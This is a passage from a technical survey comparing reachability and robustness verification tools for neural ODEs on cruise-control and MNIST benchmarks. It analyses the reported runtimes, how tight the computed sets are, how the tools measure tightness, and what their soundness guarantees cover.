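Published descriptions of the tanh version differ. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list ten hidden neurons and a second tanh on the output, while Sayed and colleagues describe 20 hidden neurons and a linear output. A tanh output stays between −1 and 1, but in the original equations the lead car's acceleration initially changes at about −4 m/s³. Unless the code rescales the output, the lead car in a model with a tanh output would brake more gradually than in the original equations.

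### One control period

Unrolling the loop into a GNODE gives 50 copies of the controller and the plant (the two cars). The first control period, with the original starting ranges, is an example of what a tool has to do in each copy.

1. The starting star set has four coefficients between −1 and 1, one for each uncertain state. The lead position is 100 + 10α₁, the lead speed 32.1 + 0.1α₂, the ego position 10.5 + 0.5α₃ and the ego speed 30.1 + 0.1α₄.
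2. An affine map produces the controller's inputs. The gap is 89.5 + 10α₁ − 0.5α₃, which ranges from 79 to 100 m, and the speed difference is 2 + 0.1α₂ − 0.1α₄.
3. The star passes through the ReLU layers, which gives a range of acceleration commands.
4. The new command replaces the old one in the eight-dimensional plant state.
5. The tool computes where the plant can be 0.1 seconds later, using a matrix exponential for a linear plant and CORA for a nonlinear one.
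6. The resulting set, converted back to a star if necessary, is the starting set for the next period.

In step 4, tightness depends on whether the tool tracks which command belongs to which state. For example, a simple controller might command half the difference between 30 m/s and the current speed. If the car responds without delay, each period reduces any deviation from 30 m/s by 5%, so a speed range of 0.2 m/s narrows to about 0.015 m/s after 50 periods. If the tool treats speed and command as independent, it must also include the case where the fastest car receives the command meant for the slowest. The computed range then grows by 5% per period and reaches about 2.3 m/s. A star can avoid this by using the same coefficients for the state and the command.

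However, keeping every coefficient can make their number grow quickly. With the approximate method, each of the controller's 100 ReLU neurons can add one per period, so 50 periods could add as many as 5,000 unless the tool simplifies the set along the way.

### The 2022 results

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the same controller and initial conditions with all three plants and proved each one safe with NNVODE. They checked that the range of possible gaps never overlapped the range of required distances. This check is stricter than the rule itself because it compares the smallest gap with the largest required distance, even if no single trajectory has both.

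| Plant | Total time (s) | Average per control period (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear neural ODE | 0.86 | 0.017 |
| Original equations | 14.9 | 0.30 |
| Tanh neural ODE | 998.7 | 20 |

The tanh plant took 67 times as long as the original equations and about 1,160 times as long as the linear plant. All three model the same motion of two cars, so the form of the equations affects running time far more here than the physical problem does.

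The second derivatives that CORA uses to bound its linearisation error probably explain much of the gap between the two nonlinear plants. The original equations have only two nonzero second derivatives, one from each car's drag term, and both are constant at −0.0002. The tanh network has four inputs and four outputs, so it has up to 40 distinct second derivatives, and each one varies across the set.

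The reachable sets looked largely similar. The original plant had the smallest and the linear plant the largest, even though NNVODE's method for linear blocks is exact at each time step. The three plants are different models, so the linear model's true reachable set may be larger, and the size of its computed set doesn't necessarily mean the analysis is loose. The similarity is unsurprising because the gap between the cars already has a range of 21 m at the start, and the initial speeds could add only about 2 m to that range over 5 seconds if both cars followed the same commands throughout.

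The proofs apply only to the learned plant models. Extending them to a real car would require a bound on how much the car's behaviour can differ from the model's.

### Wider starting speeds in TNODEV

TNODEV proves the property in a single reachability run with the original speed ranges, so Sayed and colleagues made both ranges ten times as wide to make the tool split the input set.

| Plant | Splitting rule | Cells proved safe | Iterations | Time (min) | Verdict |
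|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Naive | 8 | 15 | 4.78 | SAFE |
| Linear | MSIR | 4 | 7 | 2.72 | SAFE |
| Linear | ING | 0 | 1,087 | 120 | UNKNOWN |
| Tanh | Naive | 21 | 41 | 20.03 | SAFE |
| Tanh | MSIR | 19 | 37 | 29.61 | SAFE |
| Tanh | ING | 0 | 607 | 120 | UNKNOWN |

These proofs also cover the narrow ranges, which lie inside the wider ones. Sayed and colleagues evaluate the rule over the whole 5 seconds, but they don't describe how the check covers the moments between control updates.

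The lead position has a range of 20 m, while no other side is wider than 2. On the linear plant, the naive rule must therefore have made all its cuts along the lead position, reducing its range to 10, 5 and then 2.5 m, which gives the eight cells in the table. These cuts help because the controller receives a narrower range of gaps in each cell and so produces a narrower range of commands. The worst starting gap is still in one of the cells, which suggests that much of the looseness comes from the connection between controller and plant.

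MSIR probably cut different sides, because the positions affect nothing in the plant's equations. If the Jacobian covers only the plant, both positions score zero, and MSIR would have cut each of the two speed ranges once to get its four cells.

The longer times for the tanh plant seem to be due more to the number of cells than to slower reachability steps, the explanation Sayed and colleagues give. In their figures for the naive rule, the tanh plant needed 2.7 times as many iterations as the linear one, and each iteration took about 1.5 times as long. With MSIR, the factors were 5.3 and 2.1. MSIR also took longer than the naive rule on the tanh plant despite needing fewer iterations, so it isn't always the best default.

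The gradient rule, ING, timed out on both plants. As on the cartpole, its extra reachability runs can't fully explain this, because ING completed 1,087 iterations on the linear plant without proving any cell safe, while MSIR finished in seven. One possible cause is that ING's scores ignore the width of a side. In the original benchmark, only the positions and speeds start with a range of values. If the same is true here, ING could keep choosing to cut an acceleration or a command, whose side has zero width because its starting value is fixed. Each such cut produces two identical copies of the cell, so the tool could run forever without making progress. The naive rule and MSIR avoid this because both take width into account.

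### The original problem in ARCH-COMP

Since 2019, the original cruise-control problem, with explicit car equations, has been part of ARCH-COMP, a friendly yearly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. One of its categories covers systems with neural network controllers. The organisers aim to show what current tools can do rather than rank them.

| Edition | Tools | Benchmarks |
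|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR | 10 |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | 10 |
| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | 12 |

In the 2022 edition, the developers ran the tools on their own machines. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) gives cruise-control times of 18.6 seconds for NNV, 2.6 seconds for CORA including simulations, and less than a second for JuliaReach. NNV's time is close to the 14.9 seconds NNVODE took with the original plant that year.

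The organisers introduced shared hardware in 2023, which made times easier to compare. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) report in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* that JuliaReach took 0.5 seconds on that hardware and CORA took 5.7. CORA's time has since fallen to about 3 seconds. The 2024 edition added a navigation task and a cartpole. The cartpole has four state variables and a feedforward controller, so it differs from the 12-state benchmark.

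CROWN-Reach also joined in 2024. It combines linear bounds on the controller with Flow*'s Taylor models for the plant, and it can split the input set. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes immrax as that year's only newcomer. Like TNODEV, immrax can use mixed monotonicity. However, it lets the controller act continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so it solves a slightly different problem. Because of this, its results differed from the other tools' on two benchmarks that year, though not on cruise control.

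The latest edition kept the same 12 benchmarks, but NNV did not take part. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that JuliaReach's developers reworked its Taylor-model libraries, which made some benchmarks run notably faster.

None of the competition's editions from 2022 to 2026 included a neural ODE plant. Every plant has explicit equations, and neural networks appear only as controllers. The 2023 and 2025 reports list neural ODEs among the models that NNV supports, but no benchmark used that feature. The three earlier editions took place before NNVODE existed. Adding the learned cars would take little work, because the competition already has the controller, starting ranges and safety rule, and only the plant's equations would change.

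## MNIST classifiers with an ODE layer

MNIST is a standard dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues trained six classifiers on it, each with one ODE block between ordinary layers, to test how NNVODE handles ODEs with many state variables. The largest block has 2,704 state variables, 225 times as many as the cartpole.

### The six networks

The three FNODE models have only fully connected layers. The three CNODE models start with two convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU. The first convolution produces 26 × 26 maps, and the second moves two pixels at a time, which shrinks them to 13 × 13. Flattening the maps from 4, 10 or 16 filters gives an ODE state of 676, 1,690 or 2,704 numbers. The last layer of every model computes a score for each of the ten digits, and the highest score decides the label.

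| Model | Test accuracy | ReLU neurons before the block | ODE state variables | Neurons in the block's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNODE-S | 96.95% | 74 | 10 | 10 |
| FNODE-M | 97.72% | 96 | 16 | 10, 16 |
| FNODE-L | 97.57% | 160 | 16 | 10, 10, 10, 16 |
| CNODE-S | 97.06% | 3,380 | 676 | 10, 676 |
| CNODE-M | 98.11% | 8,450 | 1,690 | 10, 1,690 |
| CNODE-L | 96.02% | 13,520 | 2,704 | 10, 2,704 |

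None of the layers inside the blocks has an activation function, so every block is linear.

### A large state with a ten-neuron bottleneck

In the convolutional models, the block first compresses n state variables to ten numbers and then expands them back to n:

ż = W₂(W₁z + b₁) + b₂ = Az + k, where A = W₂W₁ and k = W₂b₁ + b₂

W₁ has ten rows and W₂ has ten columns. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, so A has rank at most 10, even in the model where it has 2,704 rows and 7.3 million entries.

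This makes the equation much smaller than it looks. Write y for W₁z, which is a vector of ten numbers. Multiplying the equation by W₁ gives

ẏ = W₁W₂y + W₁k

which is a system of ten equations that doesn't refer to the rest of the state. Once y is known, the full state follows:

z(T) = z(0) + W₂ ∫₀ᵀ (y(t) + b₁) dt + b₂T

The integral has ten entries, so the image can affect how the state moves only through ten numbers, and only along ten fixed directions, the columns of W₂. In CNODE-L, at least 2,694 independent combinations of the state variables change at a constant rate that is the same for every image.

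Each classifier is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network. The whole ODE block is an affine map, and so is the step from its output to the ten scores, so the two can merge into one fully connected layer. A verifier with no support for differential equations could therefore analyse the classifiers.

The benchmark is still a demanding test of ReLU layers with thousands of neurons, and of applying a large matrix to a large set. It does not test nonlinear ODEs with many states, which are hard to analyze: NNVODE took up to 20 minutes on random networks with just five nonlinear states. Large linear systems are much easier because computing their reachable sets with stars takes only one matrix exponential for a fixed time step, as Bak and Duggirala explain in *Verifying Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions* (2017).

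Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*. They point out that the only high-dimensional models NNVODE handled were linear, and they say its nonlinear models had fewer than ten dimensions, although the cartpole has 12.

### Local robustness

For an image x and a perturbation size ε, the input set contains every image whose pixels all lie within ε of the original:

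X = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

A classifier F is locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in X. To prove this, a tool computes a set containing all possible scores for inputs in X and checks that the score for the label F(x) is higher than the other nine throughout that set. The definition compares F(x′) with F(x), not with the true label, so a classifier can be robust at an image it misclassifies.

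Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested six kinds of perturbation on images with pixel values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Three apply to all 784 pixels, with ε equal to 0.5, 1 or 2. The other three apply to a subset of 80 pixels, with ε equal to 2.55, 12.75 or 25.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-image values are about 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, and the 80-pixel values are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

The full-image perturbations are tiny. MNIST stores each pixel as a whole number, so at ε = 0.5 the original is the only image in the input set that the format can store. Any other image the proof covers has fractional pixel values, such as those produced by rescaling. At ε = 1, each pixel can take up to three whole-number values, which allows an enormous number of images, though a person would struggle to tell them apart.

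The text of the 2022 paper gives the smallest perturbation as 0.05, but the results table gives 0.5. The table is probably right, because its three values double from one to the next and the later NNV 2.0 paper reports tests of two of the same models at 0.5.

Zeqiri and colleagues tested their tool, GAINS, with much larger perturbations of 25.5 to 51 grey levels on every pixel. GAINS certifies classifiers by bounding every path that the solver's discretised steps could take. At 25.5 grey levels, it certified 89% of MNIST images for a model trained with certification in mind and none for a normally trained one.

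### The 2022 results

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues sampled 50 random images for each perturbation and used approximate star sets for the ReLU layers. The first table shows how many of the 50 images NNVODE proved robust.

| Model | All pixels, 0.5 | All pixels, 1 | All pixels, 2 | 80 pixels, 2.55 | 80 pixels, 12.75 | 80 pixels, 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNODE-S | 50 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
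| FNODE-M | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| FNODE-L | 50 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| CNODE-S | 49 | 48 | 43 | 49 | 47 | 39 |
| CNODE-M | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CNODE-L | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The second gives the average time per image in seconds.

| Model | All pixels, 0.5 | All pixels, 1 | All pixels, 2 | 80 pixels, 2.55 | 80 pixels, 12.75 | 80 pixels, 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
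| FNODE-S | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| FNODE-M | 0.095 | 0.118 | 0.211 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| FNODE-L | 0.108 | 0.167 | 0.505 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.071 |
| CNODE-S | 13.95 | 15.82 | 17.58 | 1.94 | 3.12 | 4.46 |
| CNODE-M | 176.5 | 193.8 | 293.8 | 21.5 | 83.3 | 182.0 |
| CNODE-L | 1,064 | 1,089 | 1,736 | 234.6 | 522.7 | 779.3 |

NNVODE proved robustness in 1,765 of the 1,800 cases, and 25 of the 35 failures were on CNODE-S. Neither size nor accuracy explains this, since the two larger convolutional models had no failures and one of them, CNODE-L, is less accurate than CNODE-S. The weights of CNODE-S may just make it more sensitive to small input changes, but it's hard to tell with only one trained model of each size.

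The ODE block adds no over-approximation, so each failure comes from either a real change of label or the ReLU relaxation. Using exact star sets could distinguish the two cases, if the number of stars stayed manageable.

The convolutional models took far longer to analyze than the fully connected ones, and their analysis times grew much faster than their size. CNODE-M has 2.5 times as many ReLU neurons as CNODE-S but took 13 times as long at ε = 0.5. At ε = 2, analyzing the 50 images for CNODE-L took about 24 hours in total.

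The matrix exponential accounts for only a small part of this time. It is the same for every image and perturbation, so if NNVODE recomputed it for each image, computing it can't have taken longer than the model's fastest average run. That is at most 1.9 of the 14 seconds for CNODE-S at ε = 0.5, and 235 of the 1,064 seconds for CNODE-L. The rest of the time depends on the image set. Changing every pixel gives the initial ImageStar 784 basis images instead of 80, and a larger ε leaves more ReLU neurons with an uncertain sign. On CNODE-M with 80 changed pixels, raising ε tenfold made the analysis more than eight times slower.

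In the NNV 2.0 paper a year later, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues repeated a small part of the experiment on five random images at ε = 0.5. They proved CNODE-S and CNODE-M robust on all five, taking an average of 16.3 and 119.9 seconds, respectively.

### NNV 2.0 and TNODEV at half a grey level

Sayed and colleagues compared the two tools in 2026 on CNODE-S and CNODE-M, using the first 50 MNIST test images and ε = 0.5/255 on the scale from 0 to 1. Neither tool split the input set.

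TNODEV has two modes for bounding the set that enters the ODE block. The LP-tight mode solves linear programs to find the tightest bounds on each coordinate. The fast mode uses only the range of each coefficient in the star, not the constraints that link the coefficients.

| Model | Method | Proved robust, out of 50 | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNODE-S | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.83 |
| CNODE-S | TNODEV, LP-tight | 29 | 22.97 |
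| CNODE-S | TNODEV, fast | 29 | 2.20 |
| CNODE-M | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 |
| CNODE-M | TNODEV, LP-tight | 30 | 35.87 |
| CNODE-M | TNODEV, fast | 30 | 0.83 |

The classifier may mislabel the one CNODE-S image that NNV 2.0 did not verify. Sayed and colleagues require the correct label, not just an unchanged one, and with an error rate of 2.94%, the classifier would mislabel one or two images in a sample of 50 on average.

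TNODEV's fast mode verified 20 fewer images than NNV 2.0 on each model, but it was 5 times as fast on CNODE-S and 200 times as fast on CNODE-M. The speedup on CNODE-M may be misleading. NNV 2.0 handles the convolutional and ReLU layers for both tools, and TNODEV's time of 0.83 seconds may leave those layers out, while NNV 2.0's time includes them. If the 0.83 seconds does include them, NNV 2.0 must take over 165 seconds on the ODE block, the last layer and the final check. Sayed and colleagues describe the 0.83 seconds as the time for the interval propagation, which suggests that it leaves those layers out, but they don't give a breakdown. The fast mode also took less time on the larger model, which is odd.

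At ε = 1/255, TNODEV proved only one of 50 images robust on each model, in both modes. For NNV 2.0 at the same ε, Sayed and colleagues report 49 images on CNODE-S and 50 on CNODE-M, citing the 2022 paper. The CNODE-M figure matches that paper's table, but the table gives 0.96 for CNODE-S, which is 48 images; 49 is the result for ε = 0.5. The one-image error doesn't matter given the size of the gap between the tools, but the 2022 images were a random sample, so the two tools weren't tested on the same ones.

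### How the interval method loses images

On these blocks, TNODEV's usual doubled system verified no images within the time and iteration limits when every pixel was perturbed, and it took about 26 minutes per image when only one was. Sayed and colleagues therefore used the exact solution of the linear equation. TNODEV encloses the star that enters the block in a box, carries this box through the block and draws a new box around the result. NNV 2.0 then treats the new box as a star in the last layer.

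The exact solution comes from one matrix exponential. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 absorbs the constant k into a larger matrix:

Ā = [ A k ; 0 0 ], e^(ĀT) = [ M k′ ; 0 1 ]

The semicolons separate rows. Every trajectory then satisfies z(T) = Mz(0) + k′, where M = e^(AT). TNODEV can compute M and k′ once for each network and reuse them for every image.

To carry a box with lower bounds l and upper bounds u through this map, split M into M₊, which keeps the positive entries, and M₋, which keeps the negative ones. The tightest box around the result is

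lower bounds = M₊l + M₋u + k′

upper bounds = M₊u + M₋l + k′

A positive entry's term is smallest when its input is at the lower end of the range, and a negative entry's term is smallest when its input is at the upper end, so each bound is exact for its own coordinate. But different coordinates can reach their bounds at different corners of the input box, so the new box includes combinations of values that no single input produces.

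A block with two states and a one-neuron bottleneck makes this visible:

ż₁ = ż₂ = 0.549(z₁ + z₂), with T = 1

Here k′ is zero and M is [ 2 1 ; 1 2 ], to two decimal places. Suppose z₁ starts between 1 and 1.2, z₂ starts between 0.7 and 0.9, and the last layer uses z₁ and z₂ directly as the scores for two labels. The classifier picks the first label if z₁ − z₂ is positive. Both states move at the same rate, so this difference keeps its starting value, which is between 0.1 and 0.5. The classifier is therefore robust, because it picks the first label for every starting point in these ranges.

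The formula gives a box with z₁ between 2.7 and 3.3 and z₂ between 2.4 and 3.0. Within that box, z₁ − z₂ can be as low as 2.7 − 3.0 = −0.3, so the check fails. The lowest z₁ comes from the input (1, 0.7) and the highest z₂ from (1.2, 0.9), and no trajectory has both.

A star set keeps track of the shared inputs. The initial box has its centre at (1.1, 0.8) and basis vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Multiplying by M moves the centre to (3.0, 2.7) and the vectors to (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2), with the same coefficients α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. The difference between the scores is

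z₁ − z₂ = 0.3 + 0.1α₁ − 0.1α₂

which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, exactly as it should.

The box that TNODEV computes before the block can also lose information. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both depend on the same pixel and start at 1.1 + 0.1α and 0.8 + 0.1α, so their difference is always 0.3. Converting the star to a box gives the same ranges as before but loses the fixed difference.

| Set entering the block | Set leaving the block | Range of z₁ − z₂ | Proves robustness? |
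|---|---|---|---|
| Star with one shared coefficient | Star | 0.3 exactly | Yes |
| Box | Star | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Box | Box | −0.3 to 0.9 | No |

In the example, the ODE block makes the box three times as wide in each coordinate, because the absolute values in each row of M add up to 3. In the real classifiers, the largest row sum is about 10.5 for CNODE-S and 14.1 for CNODE-M. Sayed and colleagues found that the total width of the box grew by factors of about 6.9 and 8.4 on representative images. Much of this width is spurious, because the box lets hundreds of coordinates vary independently when only the ten numbers in the bottleneck control how they move.

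Sayed and colleagues attribute the gap between the tools entirely to the ODE block, because the LP-tight and fast modes verified the same number of images. However, both modes convert the star to a box before the block, so both lose the same dependencies between coordinates. The equal counts suggest that tighter bounds on each coordinate wouldn't help, but losing the dependencies could still have a considerable effect, since neighbouring outputs of a convolution depend on many of the same pixels. Converting the star to a box and then carrying that box through the block as a star would separate the effect of the conversion from that of the ODE block.

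TNODEV could easily avoid the loss after the block. The difference between two scores is a weighted sum w·z(T) plus a constant, which equals (wM)·z(0) plus another constant. TNODEV could therefore compute wM first and then bound (wM)·z(0) over the box that enters the block. In the example, w and wM are both (1, −1), which gives the correct range of 0.1 to 0.5 without a star set. Sayed and colleagues suggest zonotopes as a future improvement for linear blocks, and these would also remove the loss.

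## How far the runtime and tightness figures can be compared

Most timings for neural ODE tools come from papers that introduce one of the tools, and their authors know that tool well but have to learn the others. The papers also differ in what they time, how they measure the size of a reachable set and which version of a problem they use, so two figures for "the spiral" may not be comparable.

### Who chose the settings

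Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried three to five combinations of settings per benchmark and kept the best results. They said they were not experts in every tool and aimed to show major differences, such as one tool being 10 to 20 times as fast as another. JuliaReach's lead over NNVODE is that large on the cartpole, but its lead on the tanh spiral is smaller, at about 4 seconds, and an expert in either tool might reverse it.

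It is unclear whether "best" meant fastest or tightest, and speed and tightness often conflict. With a fixed-step method, halving the step roughly doubles the runtime and usually tightens the reachable set. On the smallest damped oscillator, NNVODE's slowest method took 19 times as long as its fastest to compute almost the same set. The settings chosen within a tool can therefore matter as much as the choice of tool.

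The tuning was also uneven. GoTube ran on the same settings throughout, and JuliaReach used its defaults on the linear spiral. For Flow*, the polynomial order rises with the horizon on the fixed-point attractor (8, 20, 30) and falls on the cartpole (30, 20, 8). All six runs timed out, so it's hard to tell whether either pattern made sense. NNVODE's own settings were also promised in the appendix but aren't listed there, although the scripts are public.

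### Why NNV 2.0 was faster than CORA

NNV 2.0 calls CORA for nonlinear ODE blocks, so the two should take about the same time on the same model with the same settings. They did in 2025, but in 2026 Sayed and colleagues timed NNV 2.0 at 4.20 seconds and CORA at 24.99 seconds on the tanh spiral.

| Benchmark | Year | NNV 2.0 (s) | CORA (s) | CORA's time relative to NNV 2.0's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
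| Tanh spiral | 2025 | 17.25 | 19.64 | 1.1 |
| Tanh spiral | 2026 | 4.20 | 24.99 | 6.0 |
| Attractor | 2025 | 11.98 | 13.22 | 1.1 |
| Attractor | 2026 | 2.16 | 12.34 | 5.7 |

NNV 2.0's runtimes fell by a factor of four to six between the two years, while CORA's changed much less. A faster computer would have sped up both. The 2026 paper gives no step size, zonotope order or algorithm for either tool, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

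Step size could explain the runtime gap. NNV's tutorial on the attractor gives two step sizes, 0.01 for integrating the equation and 0.05 for CORA's analysis. Running CORA directly with the smaller one would take five times as many steps, which is close to the measured gap. But if NNV 2.0 had switched to longer steps in 2026, its sets should have become looser, and on the attractor they apparently didn't. Judging from the published scores, NNV 2.0's set was roughly four times as large as the box from mixed monotonicity in both years.

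A one-off start-up delay, like the one that probably slowed NNVODE's first run on the random networks, fits the table better. If both tools had this delay in 2025 but only CORA had it in 2026, the table would look much as it does. The CORA versions may also differ, because NNV installs its own copy. Running each tool twice and logging its settings would distinguish these explanations.

### What the interval timings leave out

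Mixed monotonicity requires a flowpipe to bound the Jacobian, and TNODEV uses CORA to compute it. Sayed and colleagues report 0.30 seconds for "one reachability call" on the tanh spiral. They describe a call as one round of Jacobian bounds, one calculation of the shifts and one integration of the doubled system. This description omits the flowpipe computation, which is the first step of their method.

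Their splitting experiments give a way to check. On the tanh spiral, the naive rule needed two more iterations than the MSIR rule and took 4.82 seconds longer. On the attractor, it needed eight more and took 19.28 seconds longer. In both cases, each extra iteration took an average of 2.41 seconds, about eight times the reported time for a call. On the linear spiral, an extra iteration took only 0.15 seconds.

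The doubled system has four equations for either spiral, so integrating it can't explain that difference. CORA's part of the work can, because a linear model has no linearisation error to bound. The 0.30 seconds therefore probably leaves out the flowpipe. Using 2.41 seconds instead changes the comparison a lot:

| Benchmark | Compared with | Published speed-up | Speed-up at 2.41 s per call |
|---|---|---|---|
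| Tanh spiral | NNV 2.0 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Tanh spiral | CORA | 83 | 10 |
| Attractor | NNV 2.0 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Attractor | CORA | 39 | 5 |

The last column is only a rough estimate, since it comes from two splitting rules and from runs that could use several processors. The two-dimensional and five-dimensional models both took 2.41 seconds, which suggests that much of the time is fixed overhead, such as setting up the model in CORA. A better implementation might do this work once instead of once per cell.

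The speed-ups in the 2025 slides have a simpler problem. Sayed and colleagues attribute all four to the single-step method, but three of them match calculations that use a boundary-only run:

| Claimed speed-up | Calculation that gives it | Single-step method against the ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| 25 times, CORA on the spiral | 70.83 / 2.84, both boundary-only | 30 |
| 6 times, NNV 2.0 on the spiral | 17.25 / 2.84, interval method boundary-only | 26 |
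| 131 times, CORA on the attractor | 109.1 / 0.83, CORA boundary-only | 16 |
| 14 times, NNV 2.0 on the attractor | 11.98 / 0.83 | 14 |

The first two claims understate the single-step method's advantage and the third greatly overstates it, so this looks like a mix-up between rows. The poster by Sayed and colleagues repeats all three figures, but the abstract of their paper gives no speed-ups. As in 2026, the single-step times of 0.66 and 0.83 seconds may not include the flowpipe.

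### Measuring tightness

The 2022 comparison used plots, which show large differences but give no numbers. The 2025 area ratios have no stated denominator. The 2026 mean widths (the nth root of the volume in n dimensions) are computed from the zonotope itself for CORA but from a bounding box for NNV 2.0.

A thin diagonal strip shows how much this can matter:

{ α₁(1, 1) + α₂(0.01, −0.01) : −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1 }

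The strip is about 2.83 long and 0.028 wide, so its area is 0.08 and its mean width is √0.08, or 0.28. The smallest upright box around it has sides of 2.02, so its mean width is 2.02. If CORA and NNV 2.0 both returned this strip, CORA would score 0.28 and NNV 2.0 would score 2.02. An interval tool that returned the box would also score 2.02, although its set would have 51 times the area. If the strip were upright, all three tools would score 0.28.

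Sayed and colleagues explain that exact volumes of star sets require too much computation in higher dimensions, so they used the box on both benchmarks. But in two dimensions a star set is a polygon, and its area is easy to compute. In any dimension, they could have drawn a box around CORA's zonotope as well.

In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) compare the tightness of their own tool with that of CORA and JuliaReach by adding up the widths of the bounding box and dividing by the same sum for the initial set. They use this ratio instead of volume because they can compute it for all three tools' sets without further over-approximation. They report it both at the end of the run and averaged over time, and the tools' order can differ between the two. On a spacecraft benchmark, Verse had a tighter final set than CORA (1.357 against 1.431) but a looser average (0.390 against 0.303).

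Volume has other drawbacks as a measure. In five dimensions, a set can be 32 times too wide in one coordinate while its mean width only doubles. In 12 dimensions, it can be 4,096 times too wide in one coordinate for the same doubling. A flat set has no volume, so an exact result for an oscillator with extra coordinates could have a mean width of zero, however large the flat set is.

Bounding boxes hide the main advantage of zonotopes and star sets. Suppose the property is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1. It holds on the strip, where x₁ − x₂ never exceeds 0.02, but the check fails on the box, where the difference can reach 2.02. The cruise-control rule and the MNIST classifiers both depend on differences like this. The margin by which the computed set satisfies the property would be a more useful measure for both.

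### Problems that changed under the same name

| Benchmark | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | Radius 0.01 to 0.1, over 10 s (2022) | 1 s (2025); radius 0.2, horizon not stated (2026) |
| Attractor | x₁ near 0.215 and x₅ near 0.5, over 10 s (NNV tutorial) | x₁ near 0 and x₅ near 0.7, horizon not stated (2026) |
| Cartpole | 0.1, 1 and 2 s (2022) | Horizon not stated (2026) |
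| Cruise control | Initial speed ranges 0.2 m/s wide (2022) | 2 m/s wide (2026) |
| MNIST | 50 random images per perturbation (2022) | First 50 test images (2026) |

Sayed and colleagues deliberately widened the cruise-control speed range. They write that the spiral's initial set follows the 2022 setup, but their radius is twice the largest in the 2022 results. The larger radius makes linearisation harder for CORA, while the shorter horizon helps interval boxes.

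The two attractor starting points differ only in x₁ and x₅. The difference in x₁ doesn't matter, because no other state depends on it. But x₅ starts at 0.5 in the tutorial and 0.7 in the other, and the slope of tanh is 0.79 at 0.5 and 0.63 at 0.7. From the tutorial's starting point, x₅ therefore influences the other states about 24% more strongly at first, which also strengthens the loop that makes interval boxes grow. A box that is competitive from one starting point could be noticeably looser from the other.

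Hardware may matter less than these changes. The 2022 tests ran on a desktop with an Intel i7-7700 processor, and the 2026 tests on a 16-core AMD machine. For the two MNIST classifiers that appear in both papers, the average time per image at the smallest perturbation fell by only 22% and 6%. This comparison is rough because the images and software versions also differ, but NNV 2.0's time on the spiral changed far more between 2025 and 2026.

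### What "sound" covers

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use a purely mathematical definition of soundness, and a proof that a method meets it usually assumes exact arithmetic. Software has to approximate, and the tools differ in whether they account for the resulting error.

TNODEV and TIRA integrate the doubled system with an ordinary numerical solver. For ż = −z with starting values from 1 to 1.1, the smallest possible output after one second is e⁻¹, or 0.36787944. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with steps of 0.1 gives a lower bound of 0.36787977. This is about 0.0000003 too high, so the computed interval misses some possible outputs, including the one from z = 1.

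An error this small would rarely change a verdict, and a tool could account for it by proving a bound on the solver's error and widening the box by that amount. Sayed and colleagues call TNODEV sound without doing this. They also argue that a statistical guarantee is unsuitable for safety-critical systems because any chance of missing unsafe behaviour is unacceptable there, a standard that would also require a bound on the solver's error.

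Sayed and colleagues prove that the matrix-exponential formula gives a sound box for linear blocks. The proof covers the exact formula, but the program evaluates it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to about 16 significant digits. NNV's tutorial describes CORA's numerical integration as a "sound over-approximation", but for that to be strictly true of the computed numbers, the software would have to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Flow* accounts for rounding, and verified solvers such as the one in *Towards a Set-Based IVP Solver for ODEs on the GPU*, by Auer, Gillner and Alexandre dit Sandretto, use interval arithmetic to guarantee their bounds.

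GoTube's guarantee is probabilistic. Its developers replaced interval bounds on the Lipschitz constant with statistical ones because the interval bounds were too conservative. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues conclude that GoTube gives no formal guarantee on its results, which is a little harsh given its probabilistic guarantee. Even so, its runtimes aren't directly comparable with runtimes for deterministic enclosures.

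Even a perfect enclosure of the differential equation's outputs may not describe the model in use. *ResNet After All* (Ott, Katiyar and colleagues, 2021) found that a neural ODE trained with very coarse solver steps can lose much of its accuracy when a solver of equal or better precision replaces the original. Such a model depends on its solver's errors. In the earlier example of ż = −z, where a single Euler step turns every input into 0, a tight enclosure of the equation's outputs would exclude 0, the only value the deployed program computes.

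Ott and colleagues also found that training with small enough steps avoids the problem. The alternative is to verify the solver's own steps, as GAINS does. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* describes its solvers, which use variable but discrete step sizes so that a graph can represent the possible trajectories. A GAINS proof therefore applies to the program with that solver, while a CORA proof applies to the equation.

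### What a shared benchmark would need

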